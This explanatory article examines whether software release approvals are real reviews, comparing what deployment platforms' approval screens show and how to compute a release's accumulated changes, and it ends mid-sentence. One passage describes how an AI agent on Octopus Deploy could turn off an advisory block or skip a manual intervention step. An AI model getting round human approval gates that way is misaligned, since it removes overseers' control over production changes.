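# What Deployment Approvers See, and Whether Release Approvals Are Real Reviews

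## What is a release approval?

A release approval is a person's recorded decision to let a given version of software go to production, the live system that customers use. Many organisations require one before every deployment. The approver presses a button in the deployment tool, perhaps adds a comment, and the tool records their name and the time. Some organisations hope that a final check will catch a bad release. Others need to show an auditor that a second person agreed, or just want someone to choose when the release happens. Much of the confusion about what an approval is worth comes from using the same button for all of these purposes.

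### From commit to production

In an invented payments service, refunds in some currencies come out a cent short. An engineer makes a small fix and saves it as a commit, a recorded state of the code repository (the shared store of the project's source code and its history). Every commit has a commit hash, an identifier that the version-control software computes from the commit's contents, so each hash identifies one exact state of the code. Engineers usually shorten it to about seven characters, as in a1f3c20.

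The fix starts on a branch, a line of work separate from the main codebase. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) describes the usual next steps. The engineer pushes the branch to the shared repository and opens a pull request, a proposal to add the change to the main codebase. Reviewers check that the code is well written, works correctly and fits the design. If they ask for revisions, the engineer adds commits to the same branch, and they appear in the open pull request. Once the reviewers are satisfied, someone merges the change.

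All of that is merge review, the review of one proposed change before it joins the main codebase. Sousa and Correia (2026), in *Patterns for Designing CI/CD Workflows*, classify it under the "Four Eyes Principle", by which a second person inspects whatever automation can't judge, such as architectural intent. They also warn that pressure to ship can turn manual review into rubber-stamping, making it redundant. Their warning is about merge review, but it applies easily to approvals before production too.

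After the merge, an automated sequence of steps called a pipeline builds the software, tests it and deploys it. The build produces an artifact, which is the package or container image that the servers will run (a container image bundles a program with the files it needs). Its identifier is a digest of its contents. The refund fix now has a commit hash for its source and a digest for the artifact that contains it. Nobody can work out one from the other by looking, so the pipeline has to record the link between them.

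The pipeline then reaches the release gate, where deployment waits for an approval or an automatic check. GitHub's *Deployments and environments* describes a typical gate. A team lists up to six people or groups as required reviewers, and only one of them needs to approve. Reviewers need only read access to the repository. Some gates are automatic. A timer can delay the deployment for up to 30 days, and a branch rule can block code from the wrong branch. According to GitHub's *Reviewing deployments*, if a reviewer approves, the waiting job proceeds and gains access to the environment's secrets, typically the passwords and keys it needs to access production. If the reviewer rejects the deployment, the run fails. Administrators can bypass the gate unless the team has disabled that option.

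So the button has real effects, and it has them whether or not the person pressing it has read anything.

An approval also covers only one version and should lapse when that version changes. *Loop Engineering* (2026) describes a system that enforces this strictly. Coding agents, which are AI systems that write code and open proposed changes with little step-by-step direction, do the planning, building and reviewing, while people give approvals at set points. The release controller accepts only an approval tied to the exact current commit. In one run, a person replied at 05:59 with the approval phrase plus some other text, which didn't count, and the work continued only after an exact reply at 08:03. A separate approval naming the exact commit came at 13:52, and it lapsed along with the test evidence when the code later changed. The audit covers three releases, so it shows little more than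 that tying approvals to commits is feasible. The rule also shows only which version a person approved, not whether they looked at it.

### Twenty-three changes at one gate

The running example is an invented release of a payments service. The team last deployed the service at commit a1f3c20, and the release candidate is commit 9be47d1. Between them are 23 merged changes, including the refund fix. The number of merged changes in a release is its batch size, so the batch size here is 23. Coding agents wrote 9 of the changes. One change is a database migration, a script that alters the structure of the stored data. Another is an infrastructure change, an edit to the files that describe the service's cloud resources. It would replace the production database, which means destroying it and creating a new one, and the payment records would be lost unless someone has arranged to carry them across.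 All tests pass. The approver has ten minutes to review the release, or about 26 seconds per change.

The question is pressing because coding agents can produce changes faster than people can review them. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites one practitioner whose weekly commits grew from a few hundred lines to 10,000–20,000, and another who described a backlog of pull requests. Where merge review becomes less thorough under that load, the release approval may be the last chance for a person to notice a bad change, and it now covers more changes than before.

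Colleagues have already reviewed each of the 23 changes, but they looked at them one at a time. No merge reviewer has seen the accumulated changes, meaning everything that differs between what runs in production now and what the release would put there. The migration's reviewer may have assumed that the existing database stays where it is, and the infrastructure reviewer may never have heard of the migration. For many releases, though, the merge reviews may be enough, leaving nothing more to approve.

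Liu (2026), in *Beyond Object Validation*, states this formally. Every approval has a scope and can authorise only actions within it, so approving one artifact can't authorise publishing a whole release. Liu argues for checking the whole using the example of a research package that software agents had produced. Each part had passed its own checks, but the report announced 100 points and a "Gold Path" while the underlying ledger supported a score of 60 and a failed certificate. The evidence is limited, since Liu is the sole author and studied only systems from Liu's own research programme, and a contradictory report is a different kind of failure from a broken payments service. Still, it's a reason to be cautious about relying on "all tests pass" in the running example. Tests catch the faults that somebody thought to test for, and a suite that exercises the application code may not test what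 happens to the database underneath it.

### What the approver may be deciding

A release approver could be answering any of three questions: whether the content of the release is sound, whether now is a good time to release it, or whether someone other than the author has authorised it. An approval can mean yes to all three or to just one, and the record usually looks the same.

The same split appears in ITIL, a widely used framework for running IT services. Its change enablement practice combines assessing risks, authorising changes and managing a schedule, according to the 2026 edition's definition as reproduced in ITSM.tools' *ITIL (Version 5) Management Practices Explained*. AWS's *Change enablement in ITIL®4* gives the same purpose for the previous edition.

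The content decision is the one most people have in mind when they call an approval a review. A security control from the US standards institute NIST, reproduced in CSF Tools' *CM-3*, requires organisations to review proposed changes and to approve or disapprove them with explicit consideration of security and privacy impact. Approvers can't do that without knowing what the changes are, but how much they need to know depends on what they're worried about. In Microsoft's *Exercise*, a training page on manual approvals, a product owner signs off a release before it goes to production. A readable list of features might be enough for a product owner who wants to know whether the new refund page is ready for customers. An engineer worried about losing data needs to know about two of the 23 changes and can probably skip the rest.

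The timing decision requires quite different knowledge: the hour, the traffic, who is on call, and what else is going out. Microsoft's *Define approvals and checks*, the manual for its Azure deployment pipelines, describes how an approver can approve a deployment now and set the approval to take effect later, for instance in a quiet period in the evening. Azure can also restrict deployments to business hours with no human decision. Some approvals only control timing. Azure pipelines that teams define in configuration files have no queue, so two commits in quick succession can start two independent runs, and Microsoft recommends using manual approvals to control their order. The approver then needs to know which run should go first, but not what either one contains.

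The authorisation decision is about control over people. *Streamlining change approval*, from the software delivery research programme DORA, names lowering risk and satisfying regulation as the two goals of change approval. It gives segregation of duties as a common regulatory requirement, meaning that someone other than the author must approve a change so that no individual controls the whole process. DORA recommends meeting this requirement through merge review rather than through a senior manager or a change advisory board, a committee outside the delivery team that approves production changes.

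Release gates often enforce a slightly different rule. GitHub can bar a person from approving a deployment that they started themselves. It added this option in 2023, and until then, according to the notice announcing it, GitHub's *Actions* (2023), a required reviewer could both start a deployment and approve it. But the person who starts a deployment may not have written the code. In the running example, an engineer who wrote several of the 23 changes could approve the release even with the setting on, as long as a colleague had started the run. That may be harmless if a second person already reviewed each change before it was merged, but the setting alone doesn't deliver what DORA describes.

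Suppose the approval screen for the payments release shows the candidate's hash, a row of green ticks, the name of the colleague who started the run, and a button. (The next section covers what real platforms display.) This is nearly adequate for authorisation, because the approver can see that someone else started the run, and the tool records that two people took part. It's adequate for timing most days, because what she needs is mostly in her head or on the team calendar. It's useless for reviewing content, because the hash 9be47d1 identifies the release but doesn't describe what's in it.

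Decisions about what to release and when to release it affect each other. A refund fix can go out at four o'clock on a Tuesday, but that is a bad time to replace a database, so an approver who knows nothing about the content can get the timing wrong as well.

### A test for rubber-stamping

Rubber-stamping means approving a release regardless of what it contains. A simple test is whether the approver would have decided differently if the release had been bad.

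The test concerns what the approver's decision responds to, so effort matters only indirectly. An approver who spends ten minutes studying green ticks has rubber-stamped the release if a disastrous one would have shown the same ticks. A colleague who spends fifteen seconds checking only whether the release touches the database has reviewed it narrowly, against one kind of disaster. What counts as "bad" also has to match the question being decided. An approver who would refuse any release during a sale is making a real decision about timing, even if she would approve any content.

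Put in terms of probability, the test compares how often an approver says yes to bad releases with how often she says yes to good ones:

odds that an approved release is bad = odds before approval × P(approve | bad) / P(approve | good)

If the two probabilities are equal, the ratio is 1 and the approval carries no information about the release. Suppose 5 releases in 100 are bad (again an invented figure). An approver who stops 40% of the bad releases and 2% of the good ones lowers the share of bad releases among those she approves to about 3 in 100. An approver who stops 2% of the bad releases and 2% of the good ones leaves that share at 5 in 100. The second approver is a rubber stamp, though her record wouldn't look like one to an auditor because she does reject some releases.

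An approval rate alone can't show whether approvals are real reviews, because a perfect reviewer who saw only good releases would approve all of them. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) faced this problem with merge review in *Habituation at the Gate*, which followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in each reviewer's earlier reviews to 36.8% in the later ones, while comments on the code became fewer. The researchers interpret this as habituation, and the drop in comments gives that some support. But they concede that they had no direct measure of code quality, and that approving more often would have been rational if the agents had improved. To tell the two explanations apart, they would have needed to know which pull requests were bad.

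Other writers on human oversight set a similar standard. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, argues for measuring whether overseers detect problems and intervene well, rather than whether an approval widget is present. According to the law firm Stevens & Bolton, the UK data protection regulator's updated guidance on automated decisions about people counts a human's involvement only if that person has real authority, understands the basis of the output and can override it. The guidance applies here by analogy, since deploying a payments service isn't a decision about an individual's credit, but the conditions transfer well.

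*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, helps explain why an approver fails the test. In this framework, error detection depends on whether the errors are detectable, whether the overseer can spot them, and whether the available interventions work. An approver at the payments gate could fail on any of these. The screen may not show the database replacement. She may see it listed but not know what "replace" entails. Or she may understand it, but only be asked after the migration has run, so pressing "reject" undoes nothing and the request for approval is really a notification.

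A harder case is the approver who trusts the process. She knows that colleagues reviewed every change and that the tests are good, so she approves without looking, and she's nearly always right. By the test this is still rubber-stamping, because she would also have approved a bad release that had slipped past the reviewers and the tests. It may be a sensible use of her time, and the release may be quite safe, but that safety comes from the merge reviewers and the tests. Her approval adds no check on the content, although it may still satisfy a two-person rule.

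In the running example, the test compares release 9be47d1 with an otherwise identical release that lacks the change replacing the production database. On the bare screen, the two releases show different hashes but the same green ticks. This gives the approver no reason to treat them differently. To find one, she would have to open the accumulated changes, which the screen doesn't give her.

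## What do approval screens show?

Several real platforms provide approval screens close to the bare one in the payments example, with its hash, green ticks and button. The vendors document their approval steps click by click, so readers can check what an approver sees when deciding. GitHub Actions, the automation service built into GitHub, is a good example because its procedure is short and typical.

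### Approving a deployment on GitHub

The approver starts by opening the waiting workflow run, which is GitHub Actions' term for one execution of a pipeline. The run's page normally shows the commit that started it and the status of its jobs, so for the payments release she would see 9be47d1 and the ticks. According to GitHub, she also sees a notice that the run needs a review, with a button labelled "Review deployments".

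The approver uses a small form to select one or more environments to approve, since one run may be waiting to deploy to several. She can add a comment before clicking "Approve and deploy" or "Reject". None of the documented steps gives her a list of the commits since the last deployment, a diff (a line-by-line comparison of two versions of the code), or a link to either.

An approver can find more on a separate Deployments page, which she reaches from the repository's home page. According to GitHub's *Viewing deployment history*, the page lists each environment's active and past deployments, with the commit that triggered each, the logs, and the source pull request and branch. She could learn there that production is running a1f3c20, but she would have to go somewhere else to compare that commit with the one awaiting approval.

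An entry in the deployment history links to the commit that triggered the deployment and to one source pull request. Commit 9be47d1 is the code as it stood after the twenty-third merge, so its entry would most likely lead the approver to the twenty-third pull request. She could read that one carefully, approve, and believe she had reviewed the whole release, even though the change that replaces the database might be in the eighth.

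Administrators who bypass the gate fill in a slightly more demanding form than approvers do. They click "Start all waiting jobs", select the environments, and describe the reason for the bypass. They then confirm with a button labelled "I understand the consequences, start deploying", though the documented steps don't include an explanation of the consequences.

GitHub changed several features related to approvals and deployments in 2026, but apparently not the deployment approval form. In March, GitHub (2026) let workflows use an environment's secrets without creating a deployment. In September, administrators gained the option of letting GitHub's AI assistant approve proposed changes (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). That option is off by default and applies to merge review rather than deployment approval. RSS Parrot's *actions Archives*, a mirror of GitHub's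 announcements about Actions, lists no title about the deployment approval form between late March and mid-June. The manual for Enterprise Server 3.20, the self-hosted edition of GitHub, gives the same approval steps. GitHub might not announce a small redesign, so minor changes to the form are still possible.

In *Approvals Dashboard*, Osterman (2026) complains that GitHub puts every waiting run into a flat list with "no change context", which makes it easy to approve blindly. Osterman runs the company that sells a replacement, but GitHub's own instructions support the complaint about context. The replacement dashboard adds the branch, the commit hash, and the title and author of the pull request. This is a real improvement for a deployment with one pull request, but not much of one for a release with 23. The dashboard also lets approvers select whole groups of waiting deployments and approve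 them all at once, which makes it even easier to approve without looking.

### Prompts that depend on their instructions

On GitLab, which combines code hosting and pipelines much as GitHub does, the approver opens the list of environments, picks one, finds the deployment and clicks its status badge. She can add a comment before approving or rejecting. GitLab's *Deployment approvals* lists the approval details as who may approve, how many approvals the deployment has and needs, who has given them, and the history of approvals and rejections. These details serve the authorisation decision well but don't help with the content decision. GitLab may well list the changes on another page, but the approval steps don't include viewing them.

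GitLab separates approval from deployment, while GitHub's "Approve and deploy" button combines them. After a GitLab approval, somebody still has to run the job by hand, so an approver can agree to a version without choosing when to deploy it.

Microsoft's manual for Azure DevOps, its suite of development tools, shows the clearest mismatch between what a vendor expects of approvers and what it gives them. Microsoft says a manual approval ensures that deployment happens only after the designated user "reviews the changes being deployed". But the approval prompt shows only the options to approve or reject and any instructions an administrator wrote in advance, so the user has to find the changes elsewhere. Azure can also run automatic checks, such as a policy check on the container image, whose logs are available from the pipeline view. The run page and the environment's history may hold more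 information, but the prompt doesn't require anyone to open them.

Octopus Deploy, a deployment tool that works with other companies' build systems, relies even more on written instructions. According to its *Manual intervention and approval step*, the deployment pauses and a banner appears with the options "Assign to me", "Show details" (which shows the instructions) and "View log". One person takes the task, follows the instructions, and clicks "Proceed" or "Abort", perhaps with a note.

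An approver on Octopus gets about as much help as her colleagues wrote into the instructions, and the vendor's samples offer little guidance. In one, she must make sure that traders know about the deployment. Casperson's *Octopus Easy Mode* uses "Please approve deployment to Production". In Octopus Deploy's *Approvals with Manual Interventions*, she must verify that the production environment is ready. The instruction about the traders is a good one, because it concerns timing, which she can check with a phone call. "Please approve" gives her nothing to find out. None of the three is about what the release contains. Tutorial samples are naturally short, and a team can write better ones, but I'd guess that plenty of teams paste them in unchanged.

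### Screens with something to read

The review dialog in AWS CodePipeline, Amazon's pipeline service, has two tabs. AWS's *Approve or reject an approval action in CodePipeline* describes a "Details" tab with the team's comments and a link, and a "Revisions" tab with the source revisions for the execution under review. For the payments service, the "Revisions" tab would identify 9be47d1, the version the pipeline picked up, but not the 22 merges before it.

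AWS suggests pointing the link at a web application for approvers to test, or at a page with more information about the request. A team could build and link to a page that lists all 23 changes. But the team sets the link when it configures the approval step, so every release gets the same one unless somebody arranges for it to vary.

Google Cloud Deploy is the only one of these platforms whose instructions lead the approver to a comparison with production. It deploys from manifests, text files that specify which container image to run, how many copies, and with which settings. According to Google Cloud's *Promote your release and manage approvals*, the approver clicks "Review" beside the pipeline and picks a waiting rollout to reach the "Approve rollout" screen. The "Manifest diff" tab on that screen shows how the manifest differs from the currently deployed version. Google Cloud's *Viewing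 release details* describes a separate tool, the release inspector, which can compare the manifests of any two releases or environments. It opens with the same version on both sides, so the user has to choose what to compare.

The baseline is the right one. The trouble is how little of a release a manifest contains. For the payments service, the whole comparison might look like this:

```diff
  containers:
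  - name: payments
-   image: registry.example/payments@sha256:41c7…
+   image: registry.example/payments@sha256:e08b…
```

All the application code is inside the image, so the refund fix and every other code change appear together as one changed digest. The tab would make a wrong memory limit or a missing setting easy to spot. It wouldn't show the database replacement if, as is common, the team manages its cloud resources through separate files.

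Kargo, a tool from Akuity that moves releases from one environment to the next, can show an approver that kind of change. In Akuity's *Kargo Enterprise 1.12*, published in September 2026, a pipeline can generate an infrastructure plan (a forecast of which cloud resources a change will create, alter, replace or destroy), wait for approval, and then apply it. The same version made the output panel expandable and scrollable so that reviewers can read a plan or a script's log before they decide. The team has to put the steps in that order, though, because an approver who is asked before the plan is generated has no plan to read.

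### The platforms compared

The table covers what each vendor's approval instructions describe. "No" means that the instructions don't direct the approver to that information, though the platform may still have it on another page. Most of these manuals are undated, so the last column gives the month of a stored copy, except for Kargo, whose source is a dated announcement.

| Platform | Identifier shown | Commit list | Code diff | Configuration or manifest diff | Test results | Custom text or links | Documentation |
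|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions | Workflow run, environment | No | No | No | Status of the run's jobs | Approver's comment | Aug 2026 copy |
| GitLab | Deployment, environment | No | No | No | No | Approver's comment | Jul 2026 copy |
| Microsoft Azure DevOps | Pipeline run | No | No | No | No | Instructions for the approver | Dec 2025 copy |
| AWS CodePipeline | Source revisions | No | No | No | No | Comments and a review link | Sep 2026 copy |
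| Google Cloud Deploy | Release, rollout | No | No | Manifest, against the deployed version | No | None described | Apr 2026 copy |
| Octopus Deploy | Deployment | No | No | No | No, but a link to the log | Instructions, approver's notes | Nov 2026 copy |
| Akuity's Kargo | Promotion | No | No | Infrastructure plan, if an earlier step generates one | Script logs, if an earlier step produces them | Approver's reason | Sep 2026 |

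None of the seven approval procedures includes a list of commits or a code diff, even though each platform records, or could determine, which version it deployed last.

Suppose the payments team used each platform with only its standard approval step. On GitHub, GitLab, Azure, CodePipeline and Octopus, release 9be47d1 would look the same as a harmless version without the database replacement, apart from the identifiers. The same would be true on Cloud Deploy, unless the manifest included the database. On Kargo, the approver could tell them apart if the pipeline generated the plan first, she opened the output, and she knew what "replace" means for a database with payment records in it.

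Teams can improve the approval screens in CodePipeline, Azure and Octopus by adding text. A sentence such as "this release replaces the production database" would help the approver more than a long list of passed checks. Fixed instructions can't provide that, so a person or tool has to identify the replacement and write the sentence for that release. On GitHub, an earlier job might print the plan in its log, but the approver would have to look for it there.

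### Approving by phone, message or script

Many approvers never see the approval screen. GitHub (2021) added deployment reviews to its mobile app, where an approver gets a push notification, views the deployment's status and environment, and approves or rejects the job. An approver can reasonably decide on a phone whether now is a good time to deploy, but reading 23 pull requests there would be hard even if the app listed them.

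Approval requests also arrive by email and chat. In a Microsoft exercise on Azure's older release pipelines, the approver receives an email with a link and can then approve in a window with a comment box. CodePipeline can send its requests by email or, as AWS describes, to Slack. The published notification format includes the names of the pipeline, stage and action, an expiry time, links, and the team's own text, but has no field for a commit. AWS's sample text begins "Review the latest changes", but the rest of the message doesn't identify those changes.

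Some teams shorten the route to approval further. SupportSages, a cloud support company, publishes a recipe that emails the approver the pipeline's name with one link to approve and another to reject. Each link carries the pipeline's name and the chosen action but no version, so the approver couldn't tell from it whether a newer run had reached the gate by the time she opened the email.

Approving by script requires even less information. GitHub (2021) added deployment approvals to its API, which lets other programs operate the service. hugo697's *Review pending deployments for a workflow run*, a small published script, shows what such a request contains: the repository and run, the environments' ID numbers, the word "approved" or "rejected", and a comment. Microsoft's *Approvals and Checks* describes a comparable interface for Azure. An approver who uses Cloud Deploy's command line types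 the names of the rollout, release, pipeline and region, and skips the screen with the manifest comparison. Cloud Deploy also accepts approvals from service accounts, which belong to programs, so a change management system such as ServiceNow can pass on a decision made in that system.

Octopus explains most fully what this means for AI agents. By default, an agent can respond to a manual intervention just as the person it acts for could. A team can block agents, but Octopus calls the setting advisory and warns that it isn't a security boundary. Anyone with permission to edit the deployment process, including an agent, can turn the setting off. Unless the team marks the intervention step as required, whoever starts the deployment, including an agent, can skip the step. Octopus also treats an agent that uses a person's API key as a person, so the system would have no way to tell that no person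 made the decision.

### What the platform records

After the decision, the platforms keep roughly the same few facts:

- GitLab keeps the history of approvals and rejections and the users who gave approval.
- Kargo stores the reviewer, the action, the time and an optional reason. A team can add a form that collects, say, a release-note ID and writes it to the audit log.
- Octopus saves the outcome, the notes, and the user's ID, username, display name and email address.
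- CodePipeline takes a result and a summary from the approver, and its state includes the identity that last updated the action.
- Azure's checks panel shows who bypassed a check.
- GitHub, according to the consultancy SSW, shows the review information in the deployment summary.

Google Cloud's guide describes a state for rejected rollouts, APPROVAL_REJECTED, but no place for the approver to give a reason.

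Some gates, like the system in *Loop Engineering*, accept an approval only for one exact version. DocSpring's *Deploy Approvals* describes a gate that ties each approval to one commit hash and requires the approver to confirm their identity with a second factor. Approvals expire after 15 minutes by default, and during deployment the gate checks that the images match the approved commit. GitHub's package registry, npm, added a similar rule in November 2026. According to the announcement reproduced in Releasebot's *GitHub Release Notes*, one approval can now cover a batch of packages, but only the exact packages and versions shown when the maintainer approved. However, npm's rule covers publishing packages rather than deploying them, and DocSpring's gate is one company's tool.

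These rules also don't establish whether anyone looked at the change. DocSpring's approver sees a commit hash, a branch and a link to the pull request, and the sample approval command includes the note "Reviewed diff, LGTM" (short for "looks good to me"). The approver types or pastes the note, and the gate cannot check whether it is true. Octopus's notes field has the same limitation, though its sample note gives a more realistic picture of how approvals happen: "Checked with Rick, got the all-clear; Michelle is out at a meeting."

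None of the documented records has a field for whether the approver opened the diff, the plan or the log, or for how long. The timer on Osterman's dashboard measures how long the request has been waiting. Even a record of what the approver opened and for how long would be weak evidence of review, since a person can leave a tab open without reading it. Suppose one approver spends an hour reading all 23 pull requests in the payments release, and another approves it from her phone without reading any. Their records would differ only in the name, the time and any comment they typed.

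## What is in a release besides the commit on the screen?

The hash 9be47d1 identifies one version of the code, but the approver of the payments release needs to know how that version differs from the one customers are using now. If production runs a1f3c20, deploying 9be47d1 releases 23 merged changes. If a colleague deployed the previous merge an hour ago, deploying 9be47d1 releases one change, and if production already runs 9be47d1, it releases none. The approval screen could look the same in all three cases.

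### Computing the accumulated changes

A person or a program can work out the difference in five steps. The details here are specific to GitHub, but the steps work on any platform that records its deployments.

1. Find the last successful deployment of this service to production. GitHub's *REST API endpoints for deployments* describes how a program can list deployments by environment and look up the status of each, such as pending, failure or success.
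2. Take the commit hash from that deployment's record. The record may also contain a branch name, but a name like "main" points to a different commit after the next merge.
3. List the commits between that hash and the candidate. The Git command is `git log a1f3c20..9be47d1`, which lists every commit in the candidate's history that isn't in the history of the running version. GitHub's *Comparing commits* explains how to get the same comparison in a browser by putting the two hashes in the web address.
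4. Map the commits to merged changes. GitHub can look up the pull request that introduced a given commit, according to GitHub's *REST API endpoints for commits*. Several commits may lead to the same pull request, so remove the duplicates.
5. Keep the changes that affect this service, judging by the files they touch.

In step 1, a program has to check each deployment's status separately, because GitHub's list of deployments doesn't include whether they succeeded. Several production deployments can have the status "success" at once, because GitHub automatically marks older deployments inactive only in non-production environments. The program should use the most recent successful one.

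Some deployment records don't correspond to a deployment. A job that only reads an environment's passwords also creates a deployment record, unless the team uses the option GitHub added in March 2026. A nightly report that reads the production database's password could therefore be mistaken for the last successful deployment.

In the running example, the payments team squashes each pull request into a single commit when merging it. Step 3 therefore produces 23 lines, shown here with the oldest first and with line numbers added:

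```
 1  c07d51e  Fix refund rounding (#811)
 2  5e9a2b4  Update currency library (#812)
 3  b8134fd  Log declined cards by reason (#809)
 4  17fc6a0  Remove unused invoice template (#814)
 5  e2d90b3  Add timeout to bank client (#810)
 6  09ab4c7  Rename retry settings (#817)
 7  f61d3e8  Test partial refunds (#818)
 8  3ac85d2  Encrypt payments database storage (#815)
 9  a94e07b  Correct VAT label on receipts (#820)
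10  60b1f9c  Update web framework (#819)
11  d37f25a  Cache exchange rates (#816)
12  8c4ee16  Add settlement date column (#823)
13  2fb7903  Simplify refund form (#821)
14  7a1d6c5  Test expired cards (#824)
15  be50f28  Remove old logging code (#822)
16  41e8a7d  Sort payment history by date (#826)
17  c93b04f  Handle empty bank response (#825)
18  056fd1a  Update test data (#829)
19  d8a2e63  Show refund status to support staff (#827)
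20  6c17b9e  Shorten receipt emails (#830)
21  f4039ad  Fix duplicate log entries (#828)
22  92de5b1  Test currency conversion (#832)
23  9be47d1  Retry failed card payments (#831)
```

The pull request numbers are in the titles, so step 4 takes no work. Step 5 removes nothing, because this repository holds only the payments service and its database scripts and infrastructure files.

Change 12 is the database migration. Change 8 would replace the production database, but its title describes a security improvement, so an approver could read all 23 titles without suspecting it. She would need to open the change or see an infrastructure plan to find out. The list does give her 23 changes she could open, which is more than the hash gave her.

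A team that doesn't squash its commits would get a longer list that includes every "fix typo" commit. Long lists can be incomplete. GitHub's comparison returns only the newest 250 commits unless the program asks for further pages. It lists at most 300 changed files. According to *GitLab pull request configurations*, ServiceNow's change tool shows at most 100 commits and refers users to GitLab for the rest. GitHub's response also includes the total number of commits, so a tool can check whether any are missing.

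GitLab does this calculation automatically, but too late for the approver. According to GitLab's *Deployments*, the system compares a deployment with the previous one and records the newly included merge requests (GitLab's name for pull requests) when the deployment succeeds. A team that wants approvers to see the list has to run the comparison earlier. A first deployment has no previous one to compare with. Peterse's *Track deployed merge requests in the database*, the proposal that added this tracking to GitLab, handled that case by recording every merge request merged directly into the deployed branch.

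### When the simple range misleads

The five steps work when the team deploys from one branch, in order, and every deployment succeeds. Ordinary operations break those conditions quite often.

Rollbacks are the simplest example. Suppose the team deploys 9be47d1, card payments start failing, and the team rolls back to a1f3c20. The next candidate contains one change beyond 9be47d1, a fix. A tool that uses the newest commit ever deployed as its baseline will pick 9be47d1 and show the approver one change, but approving would release 24, including whichever one broke payments. On GitLab, a tool can avoid this mistake by using the most recent deployment record, because a rollback there creates a new deployment that points to the older commit.

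To review the rollback, an approver needs to reverse the commit range. `git log 9be47d1..a1f3c20` returns an empty list because the older commit contains nothing new, and an approver might conclude that nothing will change. `git log a1f3c20..9be47d1` lists the 23 changes that customers will lose. GitHub's comparison reports how many commits the candidate is ahead and behind, so a tool can flag any candidate that is behind.

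A rollback may not restore everything either. GitLab runs only the deployment jobs, so a team that handles its cloud resources in separate jobs has to run those by hand. In the payments example, redeploying a1f3c20 would bring back the old code but not the records in a destroyed database. At GitLab itself, a rollback also blocks all further deployments until a fix is merged, packaged and ready, according to the company's release handbook. This is partly why only its release managers can decide to roll back. Anything merged in the meantime adds to the next release.

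Hotfixes from another branch are more dangerous because the list looks complete. Suppose customers report double charges. An engineer starts a branch at a1f3c20, adds a one-line fix and deploys it as commit d5e0c11 without merging it into the main codebase. The range from d5e0c11 to 9be47d1 contains the same 23 changes as before. It doesn't show the approver that 9be47d1 lacks the fix or that deploying it would bring back the double charges. The reversed range again reveals the problem because it lists the hotfix. According to GitHub's manual, the company's own engineers often deploy a branch and verify it before merging, so this situation is not unusual.

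A code diff can hide the same problem. Git has two kinds, named for the dots in the command. A two-dot diff compares the two versions directly and would show the hotfix being removed. A three-dot diff compares the candidate with the last commit that both versions share, here a1f3c20, so the hotfix never appears. An approver who wants to know what will change in production needs the two-dot diff. In an older forum thread, *How to get two dot diff from Github API*, atonyxiao reported getting the three-dot version from GitHub's API, and a reply suggested fetching the commits and making the two-dot diff locally.

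Cherry-picking, which means copying a commit from one branch to another, causes the opposite error. Suppose the team had copied the refund fix onto the branch that production runs from. The copy gets a new hash, because a hash depends on the earlier commits as well as the edit. The range therefore still lists the original as new, and the approver sees 23 changes when only 22 would have an effect. This takes a little more of her attention but doesn't hide any changes. Git's `--cherry-pick` option leaves out commits whose edits match, but it misses copies that someone adjusted.

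A failed deployment may have made some of its changes before it failed. Suppose an earlier attempt to deploy 9be47d1 ran the migration and then failed while starting the new containers. The procedure correctly skips the failed attempt and goes back to a1f3c20, but the database already has its settlement date column, so no single commit describes production. Some teams run the code and the database at different versions by design. GitLab's release managers run certain migrations in a separate pipeline after the code is live, first on a staging system and then, if the tests pass, on production. An approver there needs one baseline for the code and another for the database.

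The deployment record can also be wrong about what is running. GitHub never connects to a team's servers. It stores whatever status the deployment tool reports, and that tool may report success as soon as a server accepts the request. *Loop Engineering* describes a deployment endpoint that accepted a request before the running software changed. The team then required a check of the software itself.

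When several services share a repository, the baseline can come from the wrong service's deployment. Suppose the payments repository also held a notifications service, and both deployed to an environment called "production". If a colleague deployed notifications this morning at a94e07b, the ninth commit in the list, a search for the last successful production deployment would find that commit. The approver for payments would then see 14 changes, which don't include the one that replaces the database. Separate environment names for each service, or a service name in each record, prevent this.

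Filtering by folder can miss relevant changes. If the currency library in change 2 is in a shared folder, a filter that keeps only the payments folder would drop a change that affects every refund, so the filter has to include the shared code that the service uses. GitHub also warns that a file's history can omit commits that appear in the repository's history, because Git simplifies file history by default. Checking the files in each merged change is safer than relying on a folder's history.

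Finally, a newer run can replace the one an approver is reviewing. GitHub lets teams put deployments in a concurrency group, where only one run proceeds at a time. By default, according to GitHub's *Control the concurrency of workflows and jobs*, one more run can wait, and a newer run cancels the waiting one. An approver might read through the 23 changes and come back later to a request for a commit with 26. Teams sometimes want this. A commenter in *Listing workflows cancelled by concurrency settings as failed could be misleading* describes configuring approvals so that only the latest deployment can go ahead, and complains that GitHub then displays the superseded runs as failures.

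Since May 2026, teams have had the option of letting up to 100 runs wait in a group (GitHub, 2026). Each approval then changes the baseline for the runs behind it, so a list of changes calculated when a run joined the queue may be out of date when the run reaches the front. GitHub also doesn't guarantee the order, so an older run may deploy after a newer one and accidentally roll it back.

*Changes to approval*, from Buddy, another pipeline vendor, describes the same problem. Runs piled up waiting for approval although only the latest mattered, and people often couldn't approve earlier ones because newer runs had altered the stored files the older runs needed. Buddy now makes a run waiting for approval block the ones behind it, so the approver gets a stable version to review, but a slow approver delays everyone else.

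### What the commit range never shows

Some of the accumulated changes aren't in the repository, so even a perfect commit range would miss them.

A release can differ from the previous one because the software was rebuilt. A container image usually starts from a base image, which supplies the operating system files. If the build instructions request the base image by a general name such as `python:3.13`, building the same commit a month later may use a newer one. The rebuild may also use a newer version of a library if the team requests "version 2 or later" without recording which version it got. Two builds of 9be47d1 can therefore have different digests and behave differently, even though the commit range between them is empty.

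A release also includes configuration and secrets. GitHub stores an environment's settings, passwords and keys outside the commits. A colleague could change the address that the payments service uses for the bank, and the next deployment that reads this setting would use the new address. The approver would see the usual 23 changes, but not the change to the bank's address.

People also change production by hand. During an incident, an engineer might give the database more memory through the cloud provider's website and forget to update the infrastructure files. The files still contain the old size, so the next release may reduce the memory to that size. No commit in the range changed the memory setting, so the reviewers of the 23 changes had no reason to think about it.

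Teams can find these differences by also comparing the packages in the old and new images, the current settings with those at the last deployment, and the actual cloud resources with the files that describe them.

### What the approval should cover

If two builds of one commit can differ, an approval that names only the commit covers software that the approver may never have considered. The digest is a better identifier, because any change to the image's contents changes it. The approval should still record the commit, since that's how people find the code. It should also name the version that the release will replace, because the approver judged a difference, and a difference has two ends. For the payments release, the record might look like this:

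```
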